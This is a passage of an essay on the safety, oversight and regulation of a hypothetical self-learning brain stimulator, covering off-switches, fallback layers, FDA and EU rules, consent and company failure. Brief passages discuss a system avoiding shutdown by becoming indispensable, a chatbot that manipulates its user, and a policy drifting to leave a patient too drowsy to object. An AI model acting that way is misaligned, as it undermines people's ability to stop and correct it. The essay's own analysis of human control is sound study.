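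Longer interruptions look more dangerous. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a German guideline (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024), describes a series of 434 patients. Infections forced surgeons to remove parts of the system from 15 of them, who then went two to three months without stimulation. Twelve managed at home, though they moved much less well. The other three developed withdrawal syndrome, and two of them died. In a separate group of five patients with the syndrome, surgeons implanted a new generator after an average of 23 days instead of the usual six weeks or more. All five survived and regained their independence.

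The guideline's tentative risk factors include more than five years of stimulation, more than 15 years of disease, older age, and a response so good that the patient needs little medication. If larger studies confirm them, switching off becomes more dangerous over the years even if the software never changes, and it may be most dangerous for the patients who benefit most from the device.

Doctors can also fail to recognise the problem. *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* (Azar, Jaber and colleagues, 2022) describes a 76-year-old woman who reached hospital after four days of fever and confusion. Her doctors treated her for a suspected infection for nearly a week before they considered the stimulator's battery. They replaced the generator on the ninth day, and she began to improve within hours. The earlier cases collected in the paper include two men whose stimulators had been off. Both men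 recovered after doctors switched the stimulators back on.

Stopping other devices can cause harm sooner. A person whose heart has no reliable rhythm of its own can faint or die soon after a pacemaker stops. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a pump system that gives them a small dose every five minutes. Several hours without any insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

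A device that only reads the brain can also be hard to give up. Card and colleagues report that the man who used the speech decoder at home relied on it to keep a full-time job. A woman in Utrecht with ALS had a simpler communication implant. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reports that for more than three years it was her only way to start a conversation. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) reports that she stopped using it after about seven years because her brain signals had weakened and her control had become unreliable. The implant showed no sign of a fault. Xing and colleagues treat the loss of a function as a safety problem if it risks real harm or leaves the person with no effective fallback. They want doctors to record before the operation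 what fallback the person would have.

### Stopping has to be safe before a person is in control

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt make safe stopping part of the definition of control. They set three conditions for a system that a person can shut down:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks whenever, given what they know, they should expect a worse result from letting the system continue than from stopping it.
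- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average, or E[U | shutdown] ≥ 0, where U measures how good the outcome is for the person and zero is a neutral level.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the person does no worse than neutral on average. A vigilant person asks for a stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies. The expected result is therefore never worse than stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is at least neutral.

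Unless its designers take care, a system can avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable. Suppose we score a patient's condition relative to the old constant settings, which count as 0. The learned policy has drifted and now leaves her at −4, while no stimulation would leave her at −10. If the only switch cuts the current, a fully informed patient would leave the device running, since −4 is better than −10. The device could leave her almost 10 points worse off than the old settings did before she had any reason to press the switch. If the switch restored the constant settings instead, she would have a reason to press it as soon as the learned policy became worse than those settings.

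The stimulator can become indispensable without any strategy to make itself so. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that years of stimulation make brain circuits increasingly dependent on it. A device that meets the condition of caution in its first year could therefore fail it by the eighth, so doctors would have to keep checking that stopping is still safe.

Someone who knows nothing about a system can still be vigilant by always asking it to stop, but that would make the treatment useless. The more they know about what the system will do next, the less often they need to stop it. So the patient's handset should show which mode the implant is in, whether it is still learning and when its policy last changed.

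Carey and Everitt acknowledge that constant supervision may be impractical, and they also consider a system that works out for itself when to stop. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but has worked out what the user really values and so still shuts down when that is best for them. A stimulator like this might make good decisions, but the patient wouldn't control it. Even if a device sometimes has to stop without a request, it must still obey every request it gets.

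### Four things a switch can stop

An off-switch could stop the stimulator's learning, its adaptation from moment to moment, the stimulation itself, or the power to the whole implant.

| What stops | What continues | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The latest policy keeps adjusting the current | A harmful policy stays in charge |
| Adaptation | Constant stimulation | The constant settings may no longer suit the patient |
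| Stimulation | Sensing, records and alarms | Symptoms return, with a small risk of withdrawal syndrome |
| Power | Nothing | The same, and the implant can't raise an alarm or restart by radio |

The easiest button to reach should stop both learning and adaptation and return the patient to constant stimulation. A patient who feels something is wrong shouldn't have to work out whether the cause is a new policy or an old one. Medtronic's handset already lets patients pause adaptive stimulation in this way. Stopping only the learning is more useful to a clinician, who may want to keep the policy fixed while looking for the cause of a problem.

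The off-switch should pause learning without erasing what the system has learned. The bandit controller that Gupta and colleagues simulated typically needs up to two minutes to find a good setting, and the patient isn't stable until it does. If every press erased the controller's memory, the patient would have to go through that search again.

Patients and emergency staff also need a way to stop the current, because constant stimulation can cause harm, as it did in the man who became violent after his operation. But stopping it should take a second, deliberate step, and the handset should warn the patient to have somebody nearby. Lowering the current in stages would give a doctor more time to notice trouble, although the case series above don't show whether it would prevent withdrawal syndrome.

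Cutting the power should be the hardest option to use. It stops the current no more completely than the previous option does, and it also silences the alarms, stops the record-keeping and rules out a quick restart. It might still be necessary if the output circuit failed and nothing else could stop the current.

### What a magnet does to a heart implant

Heart implants have long had an emergency control that needs no password. A doctor or paramedic holds a strong magnet against the skin over the implant, and a sensor in the implant detects it.

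In most pacemakers, the magnet makes the device pace at a fixed rate regardless of what the heart is doing. This helps during surgery, when electrical noise from the instruments can register as heartbeats and keep the pacemaker from pacing. In most implanted defibrillators, which give a shock when they detect a dangerous rhythm, the magnet suspends the detection and the shocks but not the pacing. This can spare a patient repeated shocks from a device with a broken wire, but it also leaves the patient unprotected against a real dangerous rhythm, so staff need an external defibrillator ready. Most models return to normal when someone removes the magnet.

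A magnet doesn't turn off a pacemaker or a defibrillator. It switches a pacemaker from adaptive to fixed-rate pacing, and it makes a defibrillator suspend the treatment that does the most harm when given by mistake. Many defibrillators also pace the heart. A doctor who wrongly expects a magnet to make one of these pace at a fixed rate could leave a patient who depends on pacing exposed to electrical noise.

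Clinicians can program many implants to react differently to a magnet or to ignore it. The magnet sensor usually sends a signal to the implant's own electronics, which carry out the response. This dependence on software is a small weakness when the code stays fixed, but a stimulator that rewrites its code could lose its response to the magnet as easily as its response to a radio command. Its off-switch should be as easy to use as a magnet, and the learning part shouldn't be able to affect it.

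Some older brain stimulators also had a magnetic switch that turned stimulation on or off, and shop security gates could trip it by accident. If the magnet on the imagined stimulator only restored constant stimulation, such an accident would do far less harm.

### Building the stimulator in layers

No single safeguard catches every failure, so the stimulator would need several, and each would have to work without relying on the learning part.

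| Layer | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on the output | Any command above the permitted current | Harmful patterns within the limits |
| A checker with a simple controller | Patterns that break a written rule | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Locked fallback settings | Changes by the learning part to its own replacement | Settings that the patient has outgrown |
| A stored earlier version | A faulty update | Drift that began before the copy, or a change in the body |
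| A drift monitor | Slow decline that the device's score doesn't show | Anything its sensors don't measure |
| A physical cut-off | Software that ignores commands | A failed battery, wire or electrode |

The circuit that delivers the pulses should enforce fixed limits on current, pulse length and rate of change. If the learning part selects 4.2 milliamps and the limit is 3.5, the patient gets 3.5. But the limit would also allow 3.5 milliamps all night, even if the clinician had meant it only for short periods.

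Rules about patterns over time need a separate checking program. In a method called shielding, the checker replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, and the learned controller stays in control. In runtime assurance, the checker hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have tested thoroughly. The stimulator could use shielding to slow sudden jumps in current, and runtime assurance to switch controllers after a longer breach, such as more than 30 minutes above 3 milliamps at night.

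Control has to pass to the simple controller while it can still help. A rule that waited for signs of mania might act too late, because mania may outlast the stimulation that caused it. A rule based on the stimulation current can act earlier, but it will sometimes interrupt harmless treatment.

Engineers can check a simple controller far more completely than a learned one. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that proving a system safe in every situation is intractable in general, so engineers use approximations that leave some cases uncertain. If the controller holds one constant setting, engineers can check its output in full, but they can't prove that the patient's brain will respond as it did last year.

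The constant fallback settings should sit in memory that only the clinician's programming device can change. The clinician should also test them at each visit, perhaps by running them for an hour. Settings that were once strong enough could become too weak even if the disease hasn't progressed, for example if a doctor reduced the patient's medication because the learned treatment worked so well.

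A stored copy of the old software protects against failed updates. Sirbu, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that brain implants need wireless updates, and that a failed update must never leave a device that only surgery can reset. The stimulator could load new software into a second memory slot and keep the old version in the first. If the new version failed its checks within ten minutes of starting, a small fixed program would restart the old one.

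Rolling back to an earlier version can't fix every problem. If the implant kept only its last three monthly versions and the policy began to drift four months ago, all three would contain the drift. The implant should therefore also keep one clinician-approved version that newer copies never replace. An old version may also have a security flaw that a later update repaired, so the implant should use it only until engineers can supply a corrected version. Extra memory and flexibility also have drawbacks. Sirbu and colleagues warn that more flexible hardware tends to use more power and is harder to test, and they want these implants to last at least 12 to 15 years.

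A drift monitor, which detects silent degradation, needs its own source of information. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of adverse events reported to the FDA for devices that use machine learning. More than 80 per cent of the events involved missing or wrong input data. A monitor that used the same brain signal as the stimulator would often be wrong at the same time. A wrist sensor that measures tremor, or a short test of alertness, would be a better check.

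Ngabonziza and colleagues are developing a monitor of this general kind for insulin pumps. Their system looks for an unusual relation between glucose and insulin, which can mean that someone has eaten without entering it into the pump. The examples came from 55 snacks eaten by five people, so this is early work. They note that a faulty pump can produce the same situation as a forgetful user. A monitor can therefore detect a problem without identifying its cause, so its first response should be safe in either case.

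False alarms make this more important. Suppose the stimulator drifts on one night in 500, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those nights but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal ones. It would sound about four times a year, and about 85 per cent of its alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if each alarm only switched the patient to constant stimulation until morning, but if each one cut the current to zero, the monitor could easily do more harm than the drift.

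Someone also has to find the cause. When a brain-computer interface shows an isolated technical change, Xing and colleagues propose repeating the measurement under the same conditions and checking the connections, power and software. If the change persists and remains unexplained, a doctor should examine the patient, because technical checks can't rule out damage to the tissue.

A physical cut-off could use a magnet held over the implant to move a switch that disconnects the learning processor from the electrodes and connects a separate, simple pulse generator. The processor could detect the switch but could not reverse it electrically. The patient would then receive constant stimulation even if every other program had failed. The extra generator would take up space and add parts that could break, so the clinician would have to test it regularly.

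The layers can fail together if they share parts. If three layers each missed one failure in ten for unrelated reasons, one failure in 1,000 would get past all three. But if one failure in 20 began in a shared battery or electrode and defeated all three layers, about one in 20 would get through. Adding a fourth layer with the same battery would hardly change that figure.

### One night when the patient can't act

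A hypothetical patient, a 71-year-old woman, lives alone and has had the stimulator for eight years. She takes her last tablets at ten in the evening and the next at seven in the morning. In between, she is often too stiff to reach her handset.

At 23:40, a loose connector adds electrical noise to the recorded brain signal. The learned controller classifies the noise as beta activity and outputs a command for 4.2 milliamps. The fixed limit holds the current at 3.5 milliamps, which is still enough to cramp the patient's hand and keep her awake. She would stop the treatment if she could. Because she can't, a device that learned from overrides would detect none and record the night as a success.

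At 00:10, the current has been above 3 milliamps for 30 minutes. The checker stops the learning and hands over to the simple controller, which lowers the current to her constant setting of 2.4 milliamps over the next five minutes, and the cramp eases. The implant stays in this mode until somebody has looked at the records, even if the signal seems to recover, because a loose connector could otherwise make it switch back and forth all night.

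If the checker had cut the current to zero instead, she would have gone almost seven hours without stimulation or a new dose of medication. She would probably have been stiff and frightened but would have recovered. After eight years of stimulation, though, she would have had one of the guideline's risk factors for withdrawal syndrome.

The 30-minute rule takes the place of a decision she can't make herself. A 10-minute rule would have spared her 20 minutes of cramp but would interrupt more nights when nothing is wrong. She and her clinician could choose the number of minutes in advance, while she is awake, well and on settings they both know.

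At 03:00 the connector fails completely, and the current no longer reaches her brain. The constant settings, the stored software and the magnet are now useless, because they all need the same wire. The implant can still detect the break by measuring the circuit's resistance. A wrist sensor alone might have missed the failure, since a sleeping person and a rigid one both lie still. A unit by the bed sounds an alarm and calls her daughter, who lives 40 minutes away.

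The daughter needs instructions for a loss of treatment, not for a device running out of control. The neurologist could have left her a plan with a dose of soluble medication and a number to call. She also has to tell the hospital that the stimulation has stopped, or its doctors may spend days looking for an infection, as happened with the woman in Azar and colleagues' report. The software worked as intended that night, but from 03:00 on the patient's safety depended on a working alarm and a person who answered it.

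### Open to a paramedic, closed to a stranger

A paramedic who finds this patient unconscious doesn't have her handset or password, and verifying who sent a command takes time the patient may not have. But if the implant accepted commands without verification, it would accept a stranger's too.

A magnet eases this conflict in two ways. The person using it has to be close enough to touch the patient, so nobody can use it on thousands of implants at once. And if it only switches the implant back to constant stimulation, a stranger who misuses it interrupts the learned treatment for a while but doesn't leave the patient untreated. Actions that could do more harm should require more proof.

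| Action | What it should require | Harm if the wrong person does it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore constant stimulation | A magnet held against the skin | Usually small and temporary |
| Stop the current | The patient's handset or a hospital programmer | Symptoms return, and withdrawal syndrome is possible |
| Return to an earlier version | A clinician's authorisation | An old fault or security flaw comes back |
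| Change the limits, fallback settings or software | A signed command and a device close to the patient | Possibly serious and lasting |

The second row is the hardest. A code won't stay secret for long if every emergency department knows it, but one known only to the patient's own clinic is no help in another city at night. Hospital programming devices that work only within a few centimetres of the skin would be a reasonable compromise. The implant could also record each use and alert the patient's chosen contact. This wouldn't stop an abusive partner with access to the handset, but it would make repeated misuse easier to discover.

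Radio access worsens this conflict. Sirbu and colleagues recommend that implants work with common devices and technologies, because a special handheld unit can become unavailable if its maker fails. They suggest that a standard such as Bluetooth may be enough for updates. But a common standard also lets more equipment try to connect to the implant. Mitra and colleagues found that 11 of 15 medical devices that use machine learning were vulnerable to false data from connected equipment. For more than 65 per cent of such devices, the makers' public summaries either didn't describe how they had assessed security or described inadequate methods.

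The stimulator could use common radio standards for requests to read its status or return it to constant stimulation, and apply stricter checks to all other requests. A single forged request to return to constant stimulation would do limited harm, but someone who sent one every hour could deny the patient the learned treatment altogether. The implant should therefore let the patient temporarily block remote requests, while the magnet keeps working.

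All of this assumes that the constant settings are safe. The Dutch patient had no safe setting, because enough stimulation to let him move made him manic, and without it he was bedridden. An open switch would let any stranger with a magnet choose between those two states for him. A patient like him would need a more restricted switch, a written decision about which harm to accept in an emergency, and people nearby who can carry it out.

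## Who may change, stop or keep running such a device?

Law, contracts and medical custom determine who may change, stop or maintain the stimulator, within the limits of what its engineers have made possible. Regulators have detailed rules about changes, and patients have a strong right to have a device stopped, but hardly anyone has a duty to keep one working.

### Approving a change in advance

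In the United States, a maker needs the FDA's approval to sell a high-risk implant and to make most changes that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This works for software that stays the same between applications. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA observed that the AI-based medical software it had authorised was typically "locked" before sale, while a learning algorithm may later give a different output for the same input. A stimulator could hardly learn if its maker had to apply again for every such change.

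Since December 2022, US law has let makers avoid this by using a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application and, if the FDA approves the plan, can carry them out without applying again. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for three parts. The table gives an example of each part for the stimulator, with invented limits. The examples follow the advice in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers.

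| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | A version for the stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether software or a person carries it out | Retrain the policy once a month on this patient's recordings, with the current always between 1.5 and 3.5 milliamps |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will handle data, retrain, test against fixed criteria and deliver the update | The new version obeys 300 stop commands on the bench, and tremor is no worse over two weeks |
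| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together | Effects on sleep, mood, battery life and the fallback mode |

According to Healthcare Dive, the plan must also specify whether a change will be the same in every device or vary by clinic or patient.

FDA staff illustrated the limits with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure and comes with an imaging drug. Its plan allowed retraining to make detection faster if accuracy held up. A version that was 20 per cent faster and equally accurate therefore needed no new application, but one for use with a different dose of the drug did, because the plan hadn't mentioned doses. By the same logic, the stimulator's maker could retrain the policy for Parkinson's disease but couldn't start using it to treat the patient's depression. A change listed in the plan also loses its exemption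 from a new application if it fails the plan's tests.

In the impact assessment, the maker has to compare each new version with the original device, which matters a great deal when the device changes often. Ten updates that each made the treatment 2 per cent less effective would leave it 18 per cent less effective, even if each looked acceptable compared with the one before.

### Can one patient's device learn under such a plan?

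The FDA doesn't rule out implants that change their own software. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which a 2025 version replaced, expressly covered software that changes its own model, and advised makers of implants to talk to the agency early. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, confirm that the current version covers premarket approval, the strict pathway most implants must use. Agency staff want the plan to contain few changes, each specific enough to test, and suggest clear boundaries for automatic changes.

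Tuning the current within an approved range is the easy case, because the device is still following the rule that the FDA approved and hasn't itself changed. At the other extreme, a stimulator that rewrote its own code or goal would be very hard to fit into a plan, because the maker couldn't describe the changes in advance.

A new policy falls between these and is difficult to test. Under the 2024 guidance, test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites. This makes sense for software that reads scans from thousands of people, but no other site can supply test data for a policy that has adapted to one woman's brain.

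Her own data could serve instead, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose her tremor score varies by 20 per cent from day to day, and the maker compares 14 days on the new policy with 14 on the old. If the days are independent, chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of

20 × √(2/14) ≈ 7.6 per cent

Only a worsening of about 15 per cent would stand out clearly. A policy that changed every night would never stay the same long enough for even this crude test. The original device's effect on her may also have weakened as the disease progressed, so a fair comparison would mean running the original settings again now, for days at a time.

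A stimulator that learned outside the body and received a tested policy every month or two could therefore fit a US plan. One that continuously learned new policies inside the patient would change her treatment before producing evidence for the change. The FDA could still accept that within narrow limits, but her safety would then depend mostly on those limits.

### The European rules

Europe has no direct equivalent of the US plan. Brain-computer interfaces fall under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, includes deep brain stimulation among these interfaces. Under the regulation, a maker that makes a significant change to a device must return to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices.

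Article 43(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. If the maker specified and documented a change at the first assessment, it doesn't count as a substantial modification under the Act. An unsigned industry note from ifeed (2026) reports that notified bodies are still working out what a plan for such changes should look like in practice. Until they settle this, the same update could need a new assessment under the device rules but not under the AI Act.

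Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice faults, avoid trusting it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. A handset that let the overseer stop the stimulator but gave them no way to notice that its policy was drifting would meet only part of the article.

The Act is less clear about the patient. It requires the "deployer" to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the definition excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The deployer is therefore probably the hospital, not the patient who holds the handset every day. The trained overseers would then be in a clinic that sees her a few times a year.

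None of this binds implants yet. In July 2026, *The National Law Review* described an amendment, in effect from 27 July, that postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU law, which includes implants. An implant model already on sale by then would come under the duties only if its design changed significantly, so its maker would have a reason to argue that learning is not a change of design.

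Even the 2028 date is uncertain. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the list of products that the high-risk rules cover directly. If that change takes effect, Article 14 would apply to implants only through any requirements lawmakers add to the device rules.

### Consent to software that changes

Regulators can approve an update without asking the person who will receive it. In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano describe a patient who is doing well 18 months after surgery. The implant's software has changed twice since the operation, and the version now running is not the one named on the consent form. They point out that most consent forms don't distinguish the device from the algorithm running on it.

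Existing rules offer little help with this question. Sirbu and colleagues say that doctors should seek consent at implantation and at later interventions, and they list the US consent doctrine among the rules that already apply. A second operation is plainly an intervention, but it is much less clear that a wireless update is one, even if it alters a patient's mood more than the surgery did. The FDA's advice on labelling recommends telling users what has changed and how the device now performs, but it doesn't give them a say in whether the change is made.

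Asking for consent every time would not work either. Weekly updates would mean 780 requests over 15 years, and most people would soon agree without reading them. A better arrangement would separate changes by their likely effect on the patient. She could agree once to routine retraining within stated limits, and the clinic would ask her again before the device used a wider range of current, stimulated through a different contact or began optimizing for a new goal, such as lifting her mood.

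The patient would also need to be able to refuse an update without losing her treatment. If the maker supports only the newest version, a patient who declines it keeps the old one, with its security flaws and no technical help. Her consent to an update is then much less voluntary than it appears.

The same problem applies to recordings. Tavallaii and colleagues note that a company may keep brain data and analyse them years later with far more powerful models. A patient who agreed in 2026 to share her beta rhythm for tuning could not have known what a model in 2035 might infer from it.

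### The right to have a device turned off

Heart implants have the most developed rules on stopping a device. Under a 2010 consensus statement from the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, patients who can make decisions may refuse any treatment or have it withdrawn, even if they are not dying. This includes a pacemaker that is keeping them alive. The statement distinguishes deactivation from assisted suicide and euthanasia because the patient dies of the underlying disease. If the patient can no longer decide, a legal surrogate can make the request.

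Many clinicians will readily turn off a defibrillator, which may otherwise give painful shocks to a dying person, but hesitate to turn off a pacemaker when the patient's heart can't beat reliably without it. Disagreement over deactivation is common enough that the statement lets a clinician who objects decline to do it personally, but they must involve a colleague who will.

If doctors applied the same principle to the stimulator, a competent patient could insist on stopping the current even if her neurologist feared withdrawal syndrome. The neurologist could ask her to stop in stages with somebody nearby, but couldn't refuse. She could also refuse only the learning and keep constant stimulation, if the device allowed it.

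The right to refuse treatment is weaker when the patient wants the device to continue. Suppose she likes the policy it has learned, but her neurologist thinks it is making her reckless. She can't oblige him to maintain the policy, because the right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to demand a particular one. But if she is a competent adult, reprogramming her implant against her will would also be treatment without consent. The device keeps running as before while they argue, so the patient and the clinic should agree before the operation on which mode it will use during a dispute.

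Much then depends on who counts as competent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, the test is whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. An unwise choice is not in itself proof of incapacity. This protects eccentric patients from overbearing doctors, but many people whose judgement the stimulation had impaired only slightly would also pass. The test covers the person's reasoning at the time and makes no special provision for evidence that a device has recently changed what she wants.

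### An implant removed against a patient's wishes

Sometimes a patient wants to keep a device that the company wants removed. In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista. It recorded her brain activity and warned her through a handheld unit when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication or get somewhere safe. When the company ran out of money, it told participants to have their implants removed. She and her husband tried to buy hers, even offering to remortgage their house, but failed. She was the last participant to have the implant removed.

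Gilbert, Ienca and Cook reported in *Brain Stimulation* in 2023 that she had come to regard the device as part of herself and grieved for it. Ienca has argued that removing an implant in such circumstances could violate a person's human rights.

The company's position had some basis, since an implant that nobody maintains can become infected or fail, and a trial participant normally agrees to the study's schedule, including its end. But the usual protection for participants, the right to withdraw at any time, let her leave the trial without giving her a way to keep the device. She was a research subject using an unapproved product, so her case doesn't show what a court would decide about an implant that a patient had bought.

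A patient would have more to lose if the device ran a learned policy. Another company might one day sell a similar seizure detector, but a policy that had adapted to one brain over eight years might exist nowhere else. A patient who had to give up the stimulator would at least want a copy of the policy and the records that produced it, in a form that another maker's device could use.

### When the company disappears

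The best-known case of abandonment is Second Sight's Argus II, which gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor the user wore, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. The company stopped making the device in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had received Second Sight's implants. These people lost access to repairs, replacement parts and promised upgrades. Some looked for used parts to keep their systems working, while others lost their artificial vision when a processor broke, though the implant stayed in the eye.

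Nuvectra, which made a spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. At least 3,000 people had its device, according to a 2022 investigation in *Nature*. They lost the company's technical support. Their stimulators could keep working for a time, but a fault that a technician might once have fixed could now require another operation.

Neither case seems to have brought patients a general remedy. Bankruptcy law mainly concerns creditors, and a company can often buy a failed maker's patents without taking on its patients. Sirbu and colleagues list removal after a maker's bankruptcy among the features that implants share, yet many devices stay in the body, as happened with Argus II recipients. Removal carries surgical risks, and someone has to pay for it.

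If the stimulator's maker disappeared, improvements would stop, and security repairs might too. If the learning ran on the company's servers, the implant would be left with its last policy. If the implant accepted only software that the maker had signed, only someone with the signing key could repair a security flaw. That key might sit unused in a lawyer's safe, or a buyer might acquire it and be able to change every patient's treatment.

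Some of this is fairly cheap to prevent. The maker could deposit the source code, the design of the clinician's programmer and the means of signing repairs with an independent body, which would release them if the company failed. It could also set aside money for each implant sold. If basic support cost $500 per patient a year (an invented figure), supporting 3,000 patients for 12 years would cost $18 million, or $6,000 per implant. Twelve years is the shortest lifespan that Sirbu and colleagues consider acceptable. This would be a burden for a start-up, but a start-up with no plan for those 12 years is leaving the cost to its patients.

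### Declarations without force

Two recent international texts address these problems, and neither binds a manufacturer. The Declaration of Sydney comes from the first World Conference of Computational Neurosurgery in February 2026. According to Tavallaii and colleagues, one of its articles covers the governance of brain-computer interfaces and another covers the line between therapy and enhancement. Clinicians, companies and patient groups can sign it voluntarily. Tavallaii and colleagues draw practical questions from it, including whose name will be on the maintenance contract in 2035 and who will notice if the algorithm fails silently.

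In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It isn't a treaty, so a patient can't sue under it, but governments are expected to report on what they have done. The recommendation could influence national laws. An ethics committee could already use it as a reason to reject a trial with no plan for what happens afterwards, but it doesn't help patients whose device's maker has already closed.

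### Dividing the authority

The word "oversight" can leave it unclear who is able to do what. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate the work an AI system does from the work of overseeing it, and ask which people, technology and organisation each involves. One of their worked examples is automated insulin delivery, which the table compares with the stimulator.

| | Insulin delivery | The imagined stimulator |
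|---|---|---|
| What the overseer sees | Glucose readings, trend arrows and alarms | The current mode, the date of the last policy change and a tremor reading |
| Who watches from hour to hour | The user, or a parent or school nurse | The patient, and perhaps a partner |
| What that person may do | Overrule a dose, change a target or turn off automation | Return to constant stimulation |
| Who may change the basic settings | Clinicians | The neurologist |
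| Who may change the software | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, through signed updates |

The pump user has real power in this arrangement. If the reading looks wrong, a fingerstick test can check it within a minute, and shaking or sweating can reveal low glucose before the alarm does. But Gaube and colleagues warn that automation can make users less vigilant and mask their symptoms. The stimulator's patient has no comparable test for her judgement. With the same authority, she would have less control than the pump user because she would know less about when to use it.

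Timing is another weakness. In the insulin example, routine clinical reviews happen every three months. Between reviews, a stimulator that retrained monthly would go through about three policies, and one that learned every night would go through about 90.

Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three levels of oversight: people who act in the moment, people who correct the system over time, and people who enforce the rules. Their insulin example includes only the first two, but in their air traffic control example, compliance staff can demand evidence and suspend a system. A hospital that implanted learning stimulators could give someone that role, with authority to freeze updates for all its patients if the maker's reports were inconsistent. Otherwise the maker would write, test and deliver the software and also judge the results.

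### What should the device explain?

An overseer with authority still needs to understand what has happened. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* that different people need different explanations. Most clinicians want to know which brain signals went with which symptoms and what a change of settings is likely to do, rather than a full account of the algorithm. Patients tend to want more explanation than clinicians do, because an opaque device undermines their consent. Regulators need documents that let an auditor trace a decision.

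Few devices offer any of this. Schopp and colleagues cite a review in which only about 9 per cent of studies of AI-based neurotechnology used any method to explain the AI. They propose a dashboard for a Medtronic research stimulator that would show the recorded signals, the patient's activity, the current settings, and the expected benefits and side effects of a recommendation. The dashboard is so far only a design with made-up data, so nobody knows whether it would help a neurologist catch a mistake.

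Another problem is that the dashboard explains individual outputs, not changes in the policy that produces them. One common method gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. It might show that the stimulator raised the current at nine in the evening because beta power was high. This could be accurate without explaining why the policy responds more strongly to beta power than it did in March. If the device had drifted towards stimulation patterns that left the patient too drowsy to object, the explanation for each evening's current would look the same.

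A clinician would need to know what the new policy does differently, on which recordings, and what happened to sleep, alertness and overrides after the switch. The maker could produce much of this by running both policies on the same month of recordings and making a one-page list of the hours in which they disagreed. This wouldn't require anyone to understand the network.

Schopp and colleagues would also let clinicians send structured feedback that the system could use as training data. This is sensible, but it means a clinician's comment can change how the device behaves. A neurologist who rates a quiet week as good might be rewarding the system for making the patient drowsy. The record should therefore show which comments changed the system's policy.

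### How much attention do trials give to this?

Very little discussion of these questions is published. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, Haag, Starke and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices and found only one with a dedicated ethical assessment. When the others mentioned ethics, it was mostly to record that a review board had approved the study. Sixty-two of the studies tested the device as a last resort, so the patients had little power to negotiate what would happen later.

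The researchers may still have behaved properly, since journals have little space and a discussion of consent may sit in a protocol that the reviewers didn't examine. But the studies also left out things that belong in any clinical report. Only 15 measured patients' quality of life after treatment, and 9 had measured it beforehand. Eight reported removing a system. Haag and colleagues want regulators to require a standard ethical report, which could at least make every trial state who pays for support after it ends and whether participants may keep their implants.

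### The policy that nobody approves

Even if every existing rule worked as intended, nobody would decide whether a learning stimulator's policy was right for the individual patient. The FDA would approve a method of making changes, the maker would check each new version against its criteria, the neurologist would set the limits, and the patient would have agreed to the device.

Tuning within an accepted range poses little problem, but a new policy can combine accepted settings into a pattern that the neurologist would have rejected. Requiring a clinician to sign for each new policy could prevent this, but a clinic with 200 patients and monthly updates would have 200 policies to review every month. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours, and tired neurologists would soon be signing without looking.

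The clinic could keep this work manageable by reviewing only large changes, such as a policy that moved more than a fifth of the day's stimulation to different hours. If one update in ten were that large, the work would fall to five hours a month. Small changes could still add up over a year, so the clinic should compare each policy with the last one a clinician approved, not with last month's. The neurologist would then have a reason to see the patient when her treatment had changed substantially, which could be more useful than a fixed appointment every three months.
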